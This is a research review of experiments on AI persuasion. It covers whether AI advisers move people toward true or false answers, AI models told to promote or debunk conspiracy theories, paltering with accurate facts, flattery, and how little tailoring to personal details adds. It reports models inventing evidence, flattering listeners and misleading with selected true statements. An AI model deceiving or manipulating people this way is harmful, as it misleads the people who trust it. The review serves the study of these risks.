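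Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The odds that a listener would switch were about 1.5 times as high in conversations where the adviser complimented the listener's intelligence or reasoning. This could be because flattery works or because advisers praise people who are already changing their minds. To partly rule out the second explanation, the researchers looked only at the adviser's first message and adjusted for what the listener had said before it. Flattery in that message was associated with 2.5 times the odds of switching. This is still a correlation, and GPT-5 persuaded many people while flattering in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. If flattery does work, it gives truth no obvious advantage, because an adviser can praise someone's reasoning while arguing for any answer.

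Human advisers made a false statement in 35% of the conversations in which their assigned answer was correct, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Errors like this may make a true claim sound less believable than it should.

Advisers misled people without saying anything false (paltering) in only 1.4% of conversations, though the people labelling the statements often disagreed about which ones were misleading. The advisers were allowed to lie and did, so we can't tell from these results how persuasive they would be if they had to argue for a false claim using only accurate statements.

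### Trust in the adviser

People can also resist a false claim because they distrust whoever makes it. In the third experiment, 420 students ended with a question they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the question with GPT-4.5 and had been given the correct answer after each earlier question, 67% gave in when the adviser had always been right before, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Among those who had not been given the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly.

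Feedback therefore taught people whom to believe, not how to recognise a false argument. As a result, an adviser that had been right four times in a row could talk two-thirds of students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Most people were ready to believe an AI adviser from the first conversation, and feedback mainly reduced their trust in bad advisers rather than increasing their trust in good ones.

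Without feedback, students resisted some of the unhelpful adviser's false claims early on but then trusted it as much as ever. The quiz takers also learned the answers only at the end, but their rate of following Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 points with each question. The decline for right advice was small and not significant. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that after people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders.

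The studies' designs may explain the difference. Quiz takers answered about 70% of questions correctly on their own, so Claude was usually wrong when it contradicted them, and they had good reason to become suspicious. Jones and colleagues had every adviser agree with the student twice and disagree twice in the first four conversations, always about answers the student felt sure of. The helpful adviser disagreed when the student was wrong and the unhelpful one when the student was right, but the two looked much the same to the student. Students could recognize the unhelpful adviser only by the quality of its arguments, and evidently they didn't.

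### Did the conversation itself help?

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave half of the students a bare hint instead of a conversation. In the first four rounds without feedback, 81% of students who disagreed with the AI adviser switched with conversation when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, 25% switched when the hint was right and 32% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that discussion may expose the strengths of an accurate position.

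This finding was exploratory, and the effect of truth is hard to separate from the effect of an adviser's record, because one adviser in this experiment was always right in those rounds and the other always wrong. In the very first conversations, when neither had a record, 65% switched to the truth and 59% to the falsehood, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap then grew over the following rounds, as one would expect if students were slowly learning which adviser to trust. However, their trust made no difference in the last conversation, and in the second experiment the gap was there from the start and did not grow.

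The other problem is that the hints contained no argument, so students might have done just as well reading the adviser's case as a fixed text. The conversations averaged about six messages, and longer ones were at most slightly harder for the adviser to win. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give some people a full written argument and let others question the adviser who wrote it.

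The same comparison would measure how much conversational tailoring helps true claims and how much it helps false ones. In both sets of experiments, persuaders on both sides adapted to what listeners said, and none worked from a profile of the listener. The results therefore show how truth fares when both sides can tailor this way, but not whether it would fare better if neither could.

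## Can AI promote conspiracy theories as well as it debunks them?

The first research on AI and conspiracy theories tested only debunking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suggested that earlier attempts at correction may have failed because the counterevidence was too weak and not tailored enough. They asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue against each person's version of it. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. The debunking conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, even among people with entrenched beliefs, and the effect lasted at least two months.

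In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Their corrected data cover 2,044 believers and still show a drop in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two of their own experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

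*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it mattered that the persuader was an AI by telling some of its 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief fell about equally in both groups, and the researchers credit the facts and evidence in the messages. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. But an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory also offers what look like facts and evidence, so an experiment in which the AI only debunks can't show whether it matters that the facts are true.

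### People who hadn't made up their minds

In four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in a 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for partly believing and partly doubting it. An AI model condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to talk with an AI told to promote the theory or one told to debunk it. The participant's own description opened the conversation, so the AI could tailor its arguments from the start in both groups. No group read a generic text for comparison.

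Testing undecided people allows belief to move in either direction, but it doesn't show whether AI can persuade a confident sceptic to believe a conspiracy theory. AI can persuade believers to doubt one. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested debunking on people who already believed. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had AI dispute claims of election fraud with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed them. Belief fell most among those who had been most convinced, though their belief also had the most room to fall. Sceptics may be harder to persuade, since Jones and colleagues found a clear truth advantage only among confident listeners.

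Participants also chose the theory, presumably one they found hard to settle. Someone who can see what is wrong with the evidence for a faked moon landing will choose a different theory. The experiments therefore test falsehoods that participants couldn't rule out on their own, which probably makes any truth advantage look smaller than it would be for conspiracy theories in general.

### Equal effects on average

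In the first experiment, the persuader was a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. In the second, it was the standard public version. The researchers allowed both to invent evidence. In the third, they used the standard model again but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

The table shows how many points belief in the theory rose or fell. The last column is the drop from debunking minus the rise from promotion. This difference is the truth advantage if the theories are false, and nearly all of them seem to be.

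| Persuader | Told to promote | Told to debunk | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 | −1.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | +1.0 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.55 | −10.98 | +6.4 |

When the model could invent evidence, promotion and debunking worked about equally well. These experiments were larger than most of those with quiz questions, so the lack of a difference is more informative. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that the first two experiments together rule out an average advantage of much more than 2 points for either side. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model promoted the theories just as readily.

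The experiments had no control group that went without persuasion, so small differences between debunking and promoting are hard to interpret. Suppose that thinking about a theory for five minutes would by itself have lowered everyone's belief by 1 point. The debunking AI's measured effect would then be 1 point too large and the promoting AI's 1 point too small, which would overstate truth's advantage by 2 points. Such a drift can't explain why the balance changed so much in the third experiment, unless the drift changed too.

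In the first two experiments, participants thought better of the AI when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it. In the first, they rated the promoting AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it told them more they hadn't heard before. Their trust in AI in general also rose more. Costello and colleagues point out that the promoting AI was easier to like because it affirmed something the participant already found partly credible. (The paper contradicts itself on whether this preference holds when all four experiments are pooled.) Even so, these ratings would be a poor guide to honesty, and training a model to maximise them would have rewarded promotion more than debunking.

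### When the AI had to be accurate

The truth constraint cut the effect of promotion from 11.9 points to 4.55 but did not significantly weaken debunking. Part of the drop occurred because the model made no real attempt to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In these conversations, it often started by presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

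The model's arguments for the theories also got weaker. When it tried to promote them, its effect was about 7.6 points, only 64% of the standard model's effect without the constraint. So of the 7.4-point drop, weaker arguments account for about 4.3 points and non-compliance for about 3.1. By this calculation, weaker arguments mattered slightly more, although Costello and colleagues write that the constraint worked largely through non-compliance.

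Only the weaker arguments are relevant to how well truth persuades when both sides try. Leaving out the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory as asked could bias the comparison, since it may have complied mainly when a theory had more real evidence behind it. The researchers therefore compared the conversations in which it did comply with debunking conversations in which it would also have agreed to promote the theory. Debunking was ahead by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1).

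This is the best estimate in the four experiments of how truth fares when both sides try to persuade and both must be accurate. But it is quite fragile, because the result is only just significant, the researchers did not preregister the third experiment separately, and a downward drift of 1.5 points would be enough to produce it.

The second and third experiments also used different groups of people, with average ages of 59 and 48, so the effect of the constraint doesn't come from a randomised comparison. This probably matters little, because age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed and debunking worked about as well in both groups.

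### Accurate statements, false conclusions

The truth-constrained model still raised belief in conspiracy theories, and Costello and colleagues think it did so by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. They distinguish an argument's local truth, whether each statement in it is true, from its global truth, whether its conclusion is true. Someone arguing that John F. Kennedy's assassination was a plot can correctly say that a congressional committee concluded in 1979 that he was probably killed as a result of a conspiracy. The argument is locally true, but it leaves out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a panel of scientists later rejected the committee's interpretation of it.

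Selected facts can mislead because people treat them as if nobody had selected them. If an AI can find three suspicious but accurate facts about almost any event, then hearing three such facts is hardly evidence of a conspiracy, because the AI would have found them whether or not there was one. A listener therefore has to consider how the AI searched for its facts as well as whether they are accurate.

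True statements can mislead through how they are presented as well as which ones are chosen. *JANUS* (2026) tests whether language models distort the picture when they work from true facts. It draws on older research with people, in which equivalent descriptions led to different judgments, and the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affected how people interpreted them.

Even when allowed to invent evidence, GPT-4o mostly made accurate claims. In the first experiment, an automated fact-check gave low accuracy scores to 26.5% of the claims made in favour of the theories and 11.8% of those made against them. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of promotion conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the averages for all promotion conversations. In the third experiment, belief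 rose by only 5.1 points in that quarter.

So a model that happened to be accurate was about twice as persuasive as one told to be accurate. Perhaps a model told to be truthful also adds context and caveats, which weaken a misleading argument even when every statement in it is accurate. Or perhaps the most accurate conversations in the first two experiments were about theories with more truth in them. If the first explanation is right, a model that passed every fact-check without being told to be truthful could still mislead people almost as well as one that lied.

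Rules about AI honesty could easily miss paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, argued that the most promising rules would aim to avoid "egregious untruths" rather than force AI systems to conform. That aim is reasonable, since nobody can be trusted to decide every disputed question, but a model could follow such a rule and still palter. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) classifies the ways language models disregard the truth, and it lists paltering separately from unverified claims. A fact-checker who examines statements one at a time would catch only the unverified claims.

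### Four newer models

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four of the most advanced models at the time. The researchers left every model's normal safeguards in place and gave every model permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | False claims when told to promote | Change in belief when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
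| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When instructed to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude and Grok were more persuasive when promoting, and Gemini when debunking. Averaged over the three models, promotion and debunking each moved belief by about 20 points, compared with 12 to 14 points for GPT-4o in the first two experiments. The increase was about the same for promotion and debunking. The newer models also wrote much more, so the increase may not be due to better arguments.

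Gemini was more persuasive when debunking than when promoting a conspiracy theory, partly because it didn't try to promote the theory in 12% of the conversations where it was told to. If those conversations lowered belief as much as GPT-4o's equivalent ones did in the third experiment, Gemini raised belief by about 20 points in the rest.

The models that made false claims more often were not more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok, yet it raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier evidence that false statements are not what makes AI persuasive.

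When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Costello and colleagues compare this to the truth constraint, except that nobody had told the model to be accurate. The result shows that a developer can make a capable model that rarely promotes conspiracy theories even when a user asks it to. It provides almost no evidence about how well listeners resist false arguments, because GPT-5.2 seldom made one.

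### Where debunking did better

Equal average effects can come from different patterns of change. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 8% that far. Promotion produced more small shifts, persuading many people that a theory might have some truth to it. Debunking persuaded fewer people but led more of them to largely abandon the theory.

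Part of this difference could come from the scale, because average belief started at 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65 could fall by 40 points but not rise by 40. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, and Costello and colleagues found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

Debunking also held up better after a corrective conversation. Everyone who had talked to a promoting AI was then told that it might have used false information, and talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. This left belief about 6 points below its starting level in the first experiment and about 3 points below in the second. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking AI also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of debunking persisted.

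This result offers some support for the idea that the true side wins when people hear from both, but the correction had unusual advantages. It came immediately, from a model that had access to the first model's messages and instructions, and the researchers had warned participants about deception. Few people who talk to a dishonest chatbot will get a correction like that. The corrected participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, but they still believed it more than those who had heard only the debunking, by about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second.

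The largest advantage for debunking was in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2. When promoting the theory, Claude and Grok increased the share who would post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points and Gemini by about 4, but none of these increases was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 reduced that share by 20.8 points.

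GPT-5.2's behaviour explains some of this gap, but debunking still shifted posts about three times as far as promotion did when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. Even when debunking hadn't changed people's minds, it made them less willing to share posts supporting the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. Doubt may therefore stop someone from posting more easily than a somewhat stronger belief would convince them that posting is safe.

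What people were already ready to post may also matter. Debunking reduced supportive posts by 24 percentage points, so at least 24% of people must have been ready to post in favour of a theory they were unsure about. If far fewer were ready to post against it, promotion had few opposing posts to discourage. But that wouldn't explain why promotion added so few supportive posts.

If people behave this way outside the experiment, false theories should spread less than you would expect from the changes in belief. Costello and colleagues even suggest that debunking could win out online if bots on both sides compete. But people make many decisions without posting anything. For example, a parent who has come to doubt a vaccine may refuse it without telling anyone.

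### Is persuasion blind to truth?

Costello and colleagues attribute the equal averages to people responding to anything that looks like a fact, because they can't check facts in the middle of a conversation. The pace makes this plausible. In the fourth experiment, the AI wrote an average of about 2,580 words, and the typical conversation lasted under ten minutes. Most adults would need about that long just to read the AI's messages, and participants also had to write replies. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, as we would expect if they relied on the source rather than judging each claim.

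The third experiment suggests, more hopefully, that truth does have an advantage when the persuader can't lie. True conclusions usually have more accurate evidence behind them, so a rule against inventing evidence greatly hinders the promoter while barely affecting the debunker.

These readings are compatible. Listeners could be unable to tell true claims from false ones and still move further toward the truth under the constraint, because an honest promoter has less to offer them. The advantage would then come from limits on the persuader rather than from the listener's judgment. This seems the most likely explanation, since listeners in the third experiment had no more time, no more knowledge and no new way of checking what they read.

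It would also make the advantage easy to lose. In the first three experiments, whether truth had an advantage depended on a few sentences of instructions that participants never saw. In the fourth, where the models had the same permission to lie, it depended largely on which company's model participants got.

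## How much does tailoring add to persuasion?

The conspiracy experiments had no untailored arguments for comparison, so they can't show how much tailoring contributed. Until recently, few researchers had measured how much tailoring adds to the persuasiveness of language models. Only one of the studies covered by *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly tailored its messages.

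Most experiments that measure the effect of tailoring concern contested opinions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They can therefore show whether tailoring works, but not whether it helps true and false claims equally.

### Debating GPT-4

The much-quoted 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 900 Americans first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They then rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued for or against it, as randomly assigned, in a ten-minute online debate, and rated their agreement again.

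The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and either saw the participant's personal details or did not. When GPT-4 had the details, the researchers told it to "astutely use this information". Each debate was on a topic about which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions. The researchers ran 50 debates in each of the 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3).

People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without such details (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This difference combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the details. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over human opponents, which could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so giving GPT-4 the details seems to have raised the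 odds by about 49%.

The original article called this difference significant (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% (interval −2.9% to +127.6%, p = 0.07), and Salvi and colleagues no longer say that the details gave GPT-4 a proven advantage. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain or exaggerated a small one.

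Other researchers still misread the original figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as a gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data" and includes it in a consensus that tailoring is decisive. Every persuasive text in the paper's own experiment was tailored, and the control group got neutral texts, so the experiment can't test whether tailoring is decisive.

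Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This doesn't mean that it changed 64.4% of minds or won 64.4% of debates. The figure is the same odds ratio in another form:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

If someone who debated GPT-4 is paired with someone who had the same starting opinion but debated a human, the person who debated GPT-4 ends up closer to their opponent's view in 64.4% of pairs. This excludes pairs who end with the same rating, which may be common on a five-point scale. The same conversion for GPT-4 with and without personal details gives about 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%.

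In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with participants' personal details moved them 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than human opponents did. In all the other conditions, participants tended to move toward the side they had been arguing. Someone who spent ten minutes arguing against uniforms, for example, may have become more convinced of that view. So part of the 0.36-point difference came from GPT-4 offsetting this tendency rather than winning people over.

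Human opponents did no better with the details than without them, perhaps because they had limited time to read and use them.

### A small gain, measured precisely

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives a much more precise estimate. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Without tailoring, the models raised agreement by 8.5 points relative to people who had no such conversation. Tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth as much.

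The researchers tailored arguments in three ways. The simplest was to include in the model's instructions the participant's starting rating and written reasons for it. They also trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's reasons and nine further facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. Finally, they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, it used the same kinds of information to choose the best of 12 or more candidate replies.

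The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations what had changed people's minds, so it didn't depend on a theory about which arguments suit which people. Tailoring still added less than 1 point when this model chose the replies. Across all 11 comparisons in the three experiments, the estimated gains from tailoring ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points, though several of the confidence intervals extend beyond 1 point.

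Tailoring can help only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments. Suppose one argument moves younger people by 10 points and older people by 8, while another moves both groups by 9. If the groups are the same size, either argument produces an average shift of 9 points when everyone hears it. Giving each group the argument that moves it more raises the average to 9.5. If the first argument instead moved younger people by 14 points and older people by 4, and the second did the reverse, tailoring would raise the average from 9 to 14. The British results look much more like the first case, and the researchers conclude that people differ rather little in what persuades them.

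Other changes to the models mattered more:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

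The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The researchers conclude that post-training matters more than tailoring. That is true of GPT-4o and the open models, but for commercial models the researchers' own reward model added barely more to persuasion than tailoring did.

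The researchers also tried two instructions that in effect tailored the argument to the listener. One told the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing. Both were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, by 0.78 and 1.53 points respectively, possibly because models following them made few factual claims. People might also respond better to these approaches when they come from another person.

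### Tailoring a single message

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and generic messages on immigration and on political topics in schools, in two experiments with about 3,700 Americans in total. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view through a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's characteristics and beliefs, a six-turn conversation, or questions meant to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds.

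Most of these approaches shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, and the questioning approach was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues estimate they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. They would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points, so their result is compatible with the British one.

Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text. The tailored and generic messages made much the same arguments in different words, which may help explain why tailoring didn't work. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored debates, and suggest that any benefit came from raising different issues. If Salvi and colleagues are right, Argyle and colleagues' messages lacked the part of tailoring that persuades. But the British reward model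 could select replies with different arguments and still added little persuasion, although all its candidate replies came from the same instructions.

### Tailoring to the wrong person

A persuader's profile of someone can also be wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested the effect of mismatched messages in two experiments with about 650 Americans each. Participants read six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite traits. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

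In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, correctly tailored posts did better, receiving 13.7% of the bonus, while generic posts received 11.1% and wrongly tailored posts 11.0%. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so much of the difference between the two sets of results may be due to chance.

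In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's correctly tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but rated its wrongly tailored posts lower, at 4.55. Ratings can be a poor guide to what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other experiments on charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

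The possibility of a penalty matters because real profiles contain errors. Let p be the probability that a profile is right, g the gain from a message that fits and l the loss from one that doesn't. Tailoring then pays on average only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l

If a message that fits the reader gains as much persuasion as a mismatched one loses, tailoring beats a generic message only when the profile is right more than half the time. If a fitting message gains nothing, as in the first experiment, any error makes tailoring worse than a generic message. But these experiments used deliberately extreme wrong profiles, so a company that guesses someone's age correctly but their religion wrongly would probably lose less.

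### Why the results differ

The table includes only comparisons in which the same kind of persuader worked with and without tailoring.

| Experiment | Form | Information used | Tailoring gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates with GPT-4 | Ten-minute debate | Six personal details | Odds up 48.7%, not significant |
| British political issues | Conversation of about nine minutes | Starting view and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |
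| Immigration and schools | Single message | Personal and political characteristics | None found |
| Charity posts, first experiment | Short post | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | None found in donations |
| Charity posts, second experiment | Short post | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | 2.6 percentage points of the bonus |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The uncertainty range for the effect of giving GPT-4 personal details includes zero, so this result doesn't contradict the small gain in the British experiments.

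The models in the British experiments could also adapt to the participant without a profile. Someone who opposes a new tax because of its effect on small shops will probably mention the shops early in the conversation, so giving the model that reason beforehand saves it one question at most. The 0.43 points are what a profile adds when the model is already tailoring its arguments during the conversation. A profile might add more when the persuader gets no replies. Argyle and colleagues' results with single messages don't support this idea, but their experiments could have missed a gain of 1 point.

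It is harder to say how much conversational tailoring adds. In the British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models, by 2.9 and 3.6 points respectively. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. A nine-minute conversation also contains more arguments than a 200-word message, so the extra persuasion in the British experiments may have come from the amount of material rather than its fit to the listener. The advantage didn't last in the one experiment that followed people up. A month later, the conversations with GPT-4o still had an effect of 3.2 points, and the message had an effect of 3.0.

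The kind of information used for tailoring probably matters too. A person's age and party are weak clues to why they hold a view on, say, rail fares, while a charity can easily write a post that appeals to religious readers. The charity posts were at most 280 characters long and relied on values and emotion, so a well-chosen appeal made up more of the message than it would in a long, factual argument. Information about the situation may also help. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that counterspeech (replies to hateful or harmful posts) can be more persuasive when it uses context.

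### Do facts do the persuading?

The British researchers think their models persuaded mainly by supplying information. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight they tried, and instructions that led to more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between conditions.

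The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the first British experiment, instructing GPT-4o to use facts led it to make about 6 more claims per conversation than the basic instruction, and persuasion rose by 2.65 points. In the third, with newer models, the same instruction added about 17 claims, but persuasion rose by only 2.81 points. Another instruction in the third experiment, to emphasise that other people already agreed, nearly tripled the number of claims but slightly reduced persuasion. Facts about the issue itself seem to help, but with diminishing returns.

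Evidence from real elections supports the same conclusion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and the models relied mostly on relevant facts and evidence rather than psychological techniques. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the right.

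Accuracy also fell in the British experiments as the models became more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI fact-checker rated the claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

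The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and tailoring. Such an AI would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Each conversation would contain roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in an average conversation. That is about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

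Making a model more persuasive doesn't always make it less accurate, or vice versa. When the researchers trained open models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion stayed about the same.

To test whether falsehoods themselves persuade, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be chance (p = .157). But the test was weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations under the ordinary instruction averaged about nine claims, and at that rate the increase amounts to one extra inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations.

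Inaccurate claims show no link to persuasion once the total number of claims is held constant. This suggests that falsehoods persuade no better than facts, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because falsehoods could still persuade equally well or not at all.

The psychologist Tom Stafford sees the power of facts as good news for human reason. If people were easy to manipulate, we would expect a model that knew their politics, told them stories or appealed to their moral values to persuade them better than one that presented evidence. The British results go against that expectation and make it less likely that a company could control people's opinions by collecting enough data about them.

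The less hopeful interpretation is that people respond to anything that looks like evidence, whether or not it is true. The British experiments can't settle this, but this interpretation fits the results of Allen and colleagues on fabrications and of Costello and colleagues on conspiracy theories. People can reason sensibly from what they hear and still reach a false conclusion if they have no time to check the claims. Checking a single claim may not help much, because someone who picked one at random from the most persuasive conversations would find it accurate about 70% of the time and might then trust the rest.

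## Does tailoring help falsehood more than truth?

Tailoring lets a persuader choose the argument that will work best on a particular person. The more arguments the persuader has to choose from, the better the best one is likely to be. A persuader who can invent arguments has more of them than one who sticks to the facts, so tailoring might help false claims more than true ones. But it could instead help true claims more, because people who are wrong often have a particular reason for being wrong, and a persuader who finds that reason can correct it.

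### Choosing the best of several arguments

A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows why the number of arguments matters. Suppose that each argument's effect on a given reader is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A persuader who knows nothing about the reader can only pick an argument at random, which has an average effect of 0.5. A persuader who knows how the reader would respond to each of n arguments can pick the one with the largest effect. The largest effect is below x only if all n effects are below x, which has probability xⁿ, so the largest effect averages n/(n + 1).

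| Arguments to choose from | Untailored score | Tailored score | Tailoring gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 27 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

Suppose the true side has three sound arguments and the false side has nine, some of them invented. Without tailoring, neither side has an advantage. Tailoring adds 0.25 to the true side and 0.40 to the false side, so t − f is −0.15. Then suppose a truth constraint removes the invented arguments and leaves the false side with two that are accurate but misleading. The false side's gain from tailoring falls to 0.17, and t − f becomes +0.08.

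The result also reverses without any constraint if the true side has more arguments. With nine sound arguments for a well-studied truth and only three for the falsehood, t − f is +0.15. A liar can always invent more arguments, but each adds less than the one before, and going from nine to 27 raises the average score by only 0.06. Inventing arguments therefore helps a liar most on questions where the honest side has few good ones.

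The model favors the false side by assuming that invented arguments convince people as well as real ones do. Suppose instead that the false side has three real arguments that score between 0 and 1, and six weaker inventions that score between 0 and 0.5. The best of these nine averages 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the best of the three real ones alone. Inventions help much only if people find them nearly as convincing as facts, and people often seem to.

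The model also assumes that readers disagree completely about which argument is best. If they all agreed, a persuader could try the arguments on a few people and send the best one to everyone. The false side would then score 0.90 and the true side 0.75 without any tailoring. Falsehood would still lead by 0.15, but the lead would come from T − F, and t − f would be zero. The British experiments on political issues suggest that people don't differ much in what persuades them. If so, liars get most of the benefit of inventing arguments whether or not they tailor.

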